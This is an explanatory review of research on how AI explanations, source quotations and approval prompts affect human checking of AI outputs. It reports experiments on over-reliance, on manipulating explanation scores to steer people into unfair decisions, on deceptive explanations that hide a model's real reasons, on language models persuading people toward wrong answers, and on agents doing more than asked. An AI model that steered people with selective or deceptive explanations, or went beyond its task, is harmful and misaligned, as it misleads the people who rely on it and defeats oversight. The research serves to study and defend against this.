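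Researchers should report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In the food experiment, the two explanations led to similar overall accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, people were 15 percentage points more accurate with similar plates than with the ingredient list. Separate results also let researchers estimate how the explanations would compare with a different AI. If people's accuracy in each kind of case stayed the same, similar plates would lead to better decisions as long as the AI was right less than about 83% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the ingredient list would lead to better decisions, because its small advantage when the AI is right would apply to more cases. That advantage wasn't statistically significant, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

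The trial should also record how long people take. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw two similar reviews without the AI's answer took the longest, 14.4 minutes on average, and did not do significantly better than people who saw only the review they were judging. People who saw the AI's answer and its true accuracy took 8.3 minutes and were right 74.6% of the time, more often than people who saw any of the explanations.

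Finally, the cases must be new to the system that selects the summaries, and there should be many of them. The mixed results from greying out words suggest that a trial with only a few cases can give a misleading result in either direction.

### How many decisions a trial needs

A useful summary may improve accuracy by only a few points, and detecting this takes a large trial. Suppose people are right 50% of the time without the summary and 54% with it. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

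n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 is the usual standard for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.54,

n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2484) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,450

By the same formula, Hsu and Tan could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more with 600 guesses per method, and DecSum's advantage over random sentences was half that.

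Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between those decisions is ρ, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 4,800 decisions, or 240 people, and the four groups together need about 960 people.

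Measuring over-reliance takes even more decisions, because only the cases where the AI is wrong show whether people catch its mistakes. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, detecting a change from 50% to 54% on those cases would take about 12,250 decisions per group, even if all of them were independent. Researchers can reduce this to 4,900 by making the AI wrong in half the cases, but people may then notice that it is unreliable and trust it less than they would at work.

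## What should people see when they check a language model?

People who check a language model's answers should usually see short quotations from sources, without the model's verdict or argument. The model's own explanation helps people accept its correct answers, but in most experiments it also makes them miss more of its mistakes.

Accuracy on the answers the model got wrong is the best test of a check, because someone who accepts every answer catches nothing.

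### Explanations and sources

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. For each claim, search software found ten passages, and ChatGPT used them to write a paragraph saying whether the claim was true. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

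| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

On average, people judged claims correctly 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% with the passages. They needed about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Reading both took as long as reading the passages alone and didn't significantly reduce this problem.

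Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult two-option questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

| What people saw with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
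|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links improved accuracy in both cases. Accuracy on Theta's wrong answers was low in every row because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

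If these rates held for other models, people would be more accurate overall with an explanation alone than with links alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. They would still miss 83% of the model's mistakes with the explanation, compared with 68% with the links.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may click more, so the sources don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

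Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In a 2026 fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, described by Sun, showing explanations did not increase it compared with showing none. Participants often used evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who said they relied less on the AI used the evidence more, while those who relied on it more used the explanations more.

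### Quotations without a verdict

If the screen quotes a source, people don't have to click through to read it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people who checked single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

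The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had more to contribute. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the assistant's output.

People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, which is not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

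Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may find good evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A shorter display that leaves out the conclusion helps here, because people can use the evidence without seeing the part most likely to mislead them.

Showing a confidence score next to the verdict led to significant over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone did not. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, however, the AI's answer and confidence were enough for complementary performance. One likely reason is that the assistant's confidence was low for all 280 sentences, so the score barely distinguished good verdicts from bad ones.

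The confidence scores helped more when the researchers used them to decide which sentences people should check. They accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This method was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the assistant or people alone.

As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, which left a display less room to improve their decisions and more room to worsen them. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate.

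### Arguments for and against

A checker can also read the model's best argument for each side. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reading both arguments raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. People did no better with both arguments than with the passages.

A language model can write a persuasive argument for a false claim. For example, ChatGPT was used to argue for and against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it correctly put him fifth, but the argument for it stated that he was third. A reader with only the two arguments had to guess which ranking was made up. In the Google DeepMind experiment, showing people two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues think people may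 have ignored them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a better result for two-sided explanations. High-school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and half were wrong. The table's figures for wrong answers are derived from the published figures.

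| What people saw with the answer | Accuracy when the answer was right | Accuracy when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The data are too limited to support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. Even the largest gap in the last column, 11 points, could be due to chance. People were also equally accurate overall with the full trace and the two-sided explanation (60.4%).

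Listing several possible answers has had mixed results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, for questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points, which was not significant, where they were wrong.

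In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people saw up to three candidate answers in random order, without the model's confidence. The tasks included spotting lies and unsafe plans. On questions the model got wrong, the most common answer among three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they saw the candidate answers. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of people could account for some of the drop.

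Showing people a model's other candidates is useful only if they can tell which candidate is right. On the lie-detection task, when the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random.

### What a shorter display can leave out

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. Of these details, 30% were wrong. People saw the full article, three paragraphs from it, or a language model's justification of the answer. They checked faster with the three paragraphs than with the full article, and with similar accuracy. They were also fast with the justification, but missed more errors. The researchers think the full article may be safer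 for complex answers.

The reason may be that their software chose paragraphs that shared words with the question and the AI's answer. That is enough for a simple fact. If the AI answers "Canada", a paragraph that places the study in Scotland shows the error. But one wrong answer listed logging, traffic and feral pigs as the threats to a bird, when the real threats were predators and changes in spring weather. A search based on that answer could miss the paragraph about predators, leaving the checker with nothing to compare the answer with.

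An explanation can also contain evidence that it is wrong. When people in the experiment by Si and colleagues rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta wrongly stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations were contradictory, so those questions may have been easier. Even so, a summary that kept Theta's conclusion but left out the population figures would hide the contradiction.

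Summaries of reasoning traces, which the companies behind the leading models usually show, carry the same risk. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the summary were less willing to accept correct answers than people who saw the full trace, and about equally likely to catch wrong ones. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also measures whether people can find the step where the reasoning went wrong, which they can't do if the summary omits that step.

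Breaking a question into parts can also leave out the error. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide questions into smaller ones and ask people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers think the smaller questions covered the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

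### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, for example by running commands and changing files, and may ask a person to approve each action. The request is usually short and often leaves out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but the script it runs could do anything. The request doesn't show how the script would affect the person's files, which is what matters for the decision.

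The same paper analyzes 290 user reports of problems with agents' handling of files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some people turn on to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often approval works.

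Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. One remedy from decision theory is to drop requests that the person would approve regardless of their content. Such requests have no value of information, so dropping them would shorten the review without hiding anything that could change a decision. The practitioners also described agents doing more than asked while staying within the permitted folders, so it would be useful for requests to show how the action relates to the task.

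More help can also make reviewers worse at catching unsafe plans. Shi and colleagues asked people to judge agents' plans for household tasks and similar work. Without help, participants recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans that were described in detail. They recognized 81.2% when given candidate answers and 84.9% when the task was divided into parts. People with help were better at recognizing safe plans, so they may simply have become more willing to approve plans.

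Some dangers appear only across several actions. An agent might read a confidential file, copy part of it into a report, and then ask to email the report to a client. Each action could be allowed on its own, and a request that described only the email would hide the leak. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this problem in an experiment where 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four displays. Two displays contain the same facts, but one lists past actions by time and the other links them to the consequence of approving the next action.

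This design can separate the effect of organizing the facts from the effect of adding more facts. But with 240 decisions per display, it could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more, even if all the decisions were independent.

### Auditing what a model learned from

Sometimes people have to decide whether to trust the model itself. Guo and colleagues applied their three measures of value to such an audit. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The auditor had to work out which kind of model they were checking.

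The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers work out what a feature responds to, such as insults, by looking at the texts that activate it. The auditor saw a text and one to five of the most important features.

For an ideal agent, the value of the features rose until there were three and then levelled off. By that point, the features alone provided about 96% of the theoretic value. The simulated auditor's accuracy kept improving:

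| Features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

Software that chose the shortest display sufficient for an ideal agent would therefore show only three features and lose half of the available gain. The fourth and fifth features gave the ideal agent almost no new information, but they may have repeated the same information in a form that this auditor found easier to use. Guo and colleagues' explanation, which could also be true, is that the auditor was failing to extract information it already had. They suggest training as a remedy.

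Guo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, make the auditing decisions in place of people. It doesn't get tired or bored, and the experiment didn't measure any added effort from reading two more features. A person might do best with three features because the others are distracting, or might need more than five. The confidence intervals for the gains are mostly narrow, but they describe one model's decisions and don't measure how much human auditors differ. With the market reports, language models also ranked displays in the opposite order from people. The result is a good reason to test longer displays on human auditors, but it doesn't establish how many features they should see.

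## Can a summary chosen for its effect mislead?

A summary chosen for its effect can mislead people even if everything in it is true. It may leave out the reasons for the model's output, so people misjudge how the model will behave in other cases. It can also push them towards a decision that suits whoever designed the summary.

### What people lose without the model's real reasons

Faithful explanations matter most for later cases. A physician who knows why the model gave one patient a high score can anticipate its mistakes with the next patient.

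*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this benefit. The researchers turned records from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. Eighteen language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models then acted as observers and predicted each model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar questions also came from the datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features, such as a patient's age.

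Some answers are easy to predict anyway, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86% has a gain of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

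Most of this benefit didn't require the model's own explanation, only a sensible account of how anyone might answer the question. When observers were given explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer, they still got between 88% and 95% of the original gain. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they seem to contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack.

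The averages also include some serious failures. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first answer might have accepted the principle, but it didn't help predict the second answer or indicate that gender mattered.

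Finding bias is another reason to want faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it's so short. A selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to highlight the kinds of words that people give as reasons. It chooses a negative answer because of "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight is faithful by the usual standard, because the predictor received nothing else. Yet the reader would never suspect that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer.

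People also need to know the real reasons for a decision in order to hold someone responsible for it. An applicant can dispute only the reasons they know about. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) describes several motives for hiding the real reasons. An insurer might use health information that the law forbids. A doctor might override a model's advice so that patients who pay more get better treatment, and then present the change as the model's recommendation. In both cases, a convincing explanation that hid the real reason would protect the insurer or doctor from being held responsible.

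Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to make explanations persuasive, because the person wants to understand the decision while the system is designed to convince them that it is right. They compare explaining a wrong decision to an innocent mistake, and persuading someone to accept it to a lie.

### Does a single decision need the real reasons?

Fok and Weld think a summary chosen for its effect usually doesn't mislead people, as long as they can check the answer. They point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards. The weights of a large linear model are a faithful account of how it works, but nobody could check an answer by reading them.

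This argument holds when people can check the reasons against something other than the model. For example, anyone can see whether a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, however the software found the path. The argument is much weaker for a statement about the model, such as "the score is high mainly because of the nodule". The physician can't check that statement by looking at the patient, and if it's false, they may look for an error in the wrong place.

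It also applies only to isolated decisions, and Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI can do over time. Suppose a display always mentions the nodule because physicians make good decisions when they see it, while the model relies mostly on which scanner took the image. The decisions may be good for years, but the model could start to fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, and physicians would have had no warning from the display.

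Designers can therefore give up faithfulness when they show evidence that people can check, as long as they don't present it as the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposed predict-select-verify procedure suits this use. The model first makes a prediction from the full text. A selector then picks some words, and the software checks that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The reader learns from the highlight only that these words support the answer, which the check confirms. DecSum compares predictions in a similar way.

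But the procedure wouldn't expose the bias in the film example. If "disappointed" alone also leads to a negative prediction, the software could still highlight it and leave out "Iran". The highlight's label would be accurate, but the reader would know no more about why the model gave its answer.

### Keeping the other reasons available

One compromise is to grey out the less relevant reasons, as Lai and colleagues did with words in film reviews. A reader can still see that the model gave weight to "Iran", even if the grey makes the word look unimportant. This works for ten words in a short review, but with hundreds of reasons, the grey ones would take up most of the screen and the display would hardly be a summary.

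The other compromise is to show a short selection and provide the full list on request. This saves space, but Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations take more time and effort, and can reinforce people's biases. Many people also won't ask for the full list. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a link to a source. The full list is therefore more useful to an auditor or a rejected applicant, who has a reason to look for problems, than to someone with fifty cases to review.

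Greying out protects people better during the decision, because they can see evidence of a problem without first suspecting one. Where there isn't space for it, the display could at least show how many reasons it has left out and whether any support the opposite decision. Both compromises assume that the full list is faithful.

### Steering people with a model of their behaviour

If software can predict how people will respond to an explanation, it can search for the explanation that produces a chosen response. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used this method both to improve people's decisions and to make those decisions less fair.

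The researchers first recorded how people made decisions when given an AI's recommendation and a list of feature scores. Some participants saw LIME or SHAP scores. Others saw lists in which some scores had been randomly removed or exaggerated, which showed how people react to unusual explanations. There were four kinds of cases, and each participant judged 15 cases of one kind.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Participants | Behaviour model's accuracy |
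|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 76% | 78 | 74% |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 76% |

The behaviour model is a small neural network that predicts the person's decision. Its inputs are the case's features x, the AI's recommendation, the scores e, and the product of each feature and its score, x ∘ e. The products allow for the possibility that a high score draws the person's attention to a feature.

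To alter an explanation, the software starts with random scores e′ and tries to minimize

L(e′) = −ln q(e′) + 0.01 c(e′)

Here q is the predicted probability that the person makes the target decision. The penalty c is 0 if the scores add up in favor of the AI's recommendation and 1 if they don't. The software calculates how a small change in each score would affect L, adjusts all the scores slightly to reduce L, and repeats this up to 100 times. It stops early if q rises above about 90%.

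As a simplified example, suppose the AI predicts a high income, and people's log-odds of agreeing are 2 × (education score) + 0.5 × (working-hours score). With scores of 0.4 and 0.2, a person has a 71% chance of agreeing. Changing the scores to −0.4 and 0.5 lowers the chance to 37%. The new scores still add up to more than zero, so they formally support the prediction, but they lead most people to reject it.

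Even this weak requirement may not have held. Because the penalty jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in the scores almost never affects it, so the procedure gets no information about how to avoid it.

For the hostile test, the researchers chose targets that would make people's decisions unfair. The altered scores pushed people to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. In the other two tasks, the target decisions were to call Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning ones unbiased, and to call texts toxic when they attacked white people but not when they attacked Black people. For each task, 65 to 92 new participants saw the altered scores, and others saw LIME or SHAP. Everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same cases.

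People's decisions became less fair. For income and reoffending, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates was significantly larger than with LIME or SHAP. A false positive is, for example, predicting that someone would reoffend when they didn't. For biased texts, the gap in false negative rates was significantly larger. The result for toxic texts was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

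In the helpful test, the target was an answer that combined the AI's prediction with a person's unaided decision, which was generally more accurate than either alone. Compared with LIME and SHAP, the altered scores significantly improved accuracy on income, reoffending and biased texts, but not on toxic texts, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

The altered scores came from random numbers and a model of human behaviour, and the software that produced them had no access to the AI. The scores therefore didn't describe how the AI reached its answers, yet people made better decisions with them than with real attempts to explain the AI. This is strong evidence that an explanation can help without being faithful. However, no group in the experiment saw the combined answer directly. Showing it might have helped more and would not have misled anyone about the AI.

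Participants rated the altered scores about as highly as LIME and SHAP for transparency, usefulness and trust, in both the helpful and the hostile test. Li and Yin conclude that people generally can't detect the manipulation. Ratings test this only indirectly, and asking participants directly whether the scores looked wrong might have given a different result. But the ratings do show that a designer couldn't rely on user complaints to discover that an explanation was steering users.

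### Deceptive explanations in plain view

Some deceptions require no behaviour model. Schneider and colleagues showed crowdworkers film reviews that software had classified as positive or negative, with the supporting words highlighted. For some reviews, they reversed the classification and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. The 140 people in the analysis rated their agreement with each classification from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for the real classifications and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

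The difference is statistically significant but very small for such an easy task. Many participants may not have read the reviews carefully. No group saw the reversed answers without highlights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to the highlights.

Persuasive prose can also increase agreement without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

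People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had no such effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. So a rule against emotional or exaggerated language would not prevent over-reliance.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) also found that a neutral tone worked well for deception, especially when the explanation cited sources or statistics. They showed over 200 participants ordinary explanations of right answers and persuasive explanations of wrong ones. When participants said they based their trust on the explanation, they trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones (4.53 for wrong answers, 4.59 for right ones). When they relied on their own knowledge,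 they trusted the wrong answers much less (4.47 and 5.76).

The first comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because people who noticed a mistake would tend to credit their own knowledge and so wouldn't be counted in it. Participants also trusted wrong answers less on easy questions. People are most likely to be misled when they know too little to check an answer, which is also when they have the most to gain from an AI's help.

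Language models can already mislead people through persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were both better than paid people at steering participants to wrong answers, but only Claude was also better at steering them to right ones.

### Two true summaries, two opposite choices

A designer can steer a decision without inventing or distorting anything. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of disease before the physician sees any details, and the record contains four findings. A nodule has grown, which multiplies the odds of disease by 4. The patient smokes, which doubles them. The nodule also has a smooth edge and contains calcium, each of which halves them. Assume that the findings are independent given disease status, and that the physician takes whatever the screen shows at face value.

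As in the earlier examples, a biopsy is worth the probability of disease and no biopsy is worth 0.5.

| Findings on the screen | Odds multiplied by | Physician's estimate of the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and smoking | 8 | 77% | Biopsy |
| Smooth edge and calcium | 0.25 | 10% | No biopsy |
| Growth and smooth edge | 2 | 46% | No biopsy |
| All four | 2 | 46% | No biopsy |

A clinic that earns money from biopsies could show the physician only the growth and the smoking, while an insurer that pays for them could show only the smooth edge and the calcium. Both summaries would be short, accurate and relevant. A summary showing the growth and the smooth edge would take up no more space, but it would leave the physician with the same estimate as the full record.

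### Telling help from manipulation

One proposed safeguard is to reward a system for correct decisions rather than for agreement with the AI. If the AI wrongly recommended a biopsy for this patient, a system rewarded for agreement would favor the summary that mentions growth and smoking. Rewarding the best decision would rule that summary out.

But rewarding the best decision doesn't ensure a balanced summary. People don't always act on their beliefs, and a physician who thinks the risk is 10% is less likely to order a biopsy than one who thinks it is 46%. A system like Li and Yin's, which maximizes the chance of the target decision, would therefore select the smooth edge and the calcium. The physician would rightly decline the biopsy, but for a poor reason. They would also skip the early follow-up visit described above, which is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 40%. Skipping the visit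 lowers expected utility by about 0.06, more than the 0.04 lost to a needless biopsy.

It would be safer to reward summaries that leave readers with the same estimate they would reach from the full record. The growth and the smooth edge would then be selected. This approach requires a reliable estimate from the full record, and it gives up some influence over people who would act better with exaggerated beliefs.

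Matching the full record also helps when people have different goals. The value of 0.5 for no biopsy is a judgement about how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless procedure. A patient who is more afraid of missing the disease might set it at 0.4, which would make a biopsy the right choice at a risk of 46%. A system that treats "no biopsy" as the correct answer would steer this patient away from what they want. The utilities determine what counts as help, so they should come from the person who has to live with the decision. An accurate estimate of the risk lets both patients make the choice that suits them.

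Disclosing the selection rule lets a careful reader correct for it. Suppose the physician knows that the screen shows only the two findings that raise the risk most and omits two others. At an estimate of 77%, the odds of disease are about 3.4 to 1, so a biopsy would stop being worthwhile if the missing findings cut the odds to less than 29% of their current value. In this case, the missing findings cut the odds to 25% of that value. The physician can't know this without seeing them, but does know that they are worth checking.

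Evidence that people make such corrections is mixed. Tetlock and Boettger's participants ignored irrelevant facts once they knew the selection was random, but Lai and Tan's participants relied more on the AI even after reading that it was only 50% accurate. Disclosure is unlikely to protect someone in a hurry, especially if it is vague about what is missing.

Outside auditors don't depend on the user's attention, but they have to check more than whether each statement is true. They could compare the decisions people make when given the summary with those they make when given the full record, and look at error rates for different groups. Such an audit could have revealed the unfair decisions in Li and Yin's hostile test, which the participants' ratings did not reveal.

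Auditors can sometimes prove that a hidden factor matters without seeing inside the model. Schneider and colleagues show that if two applications differ only in one feature, such as the applicant's sex, and the model decides them differently, that feature must have influenced the decision. But real data may contain no such pair, and some deceptions are impossible to detect from the outputs alone. For example, if a system always swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and gives explanations to match, only someone who knows what a cat is can notice.

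Schneider and colleagues also tested software that detects suspicious explanations. One version trains 35 imitations of the model on its reported decisions and raises an alarm if the model's explanations differ unusually far from the imitations' average. It detected large distortions well but small ones poorly. A detector built to find omissions could also raise a false alarm about an honest decision-focused summary, because such a summary leaves out most of the reasons on purpose.

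Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself, so they can compare its explanations with ones they generate themselves. To judge a decision-focused summary, auditors would also need the selection rule, the target decision and the reasons the system left out.
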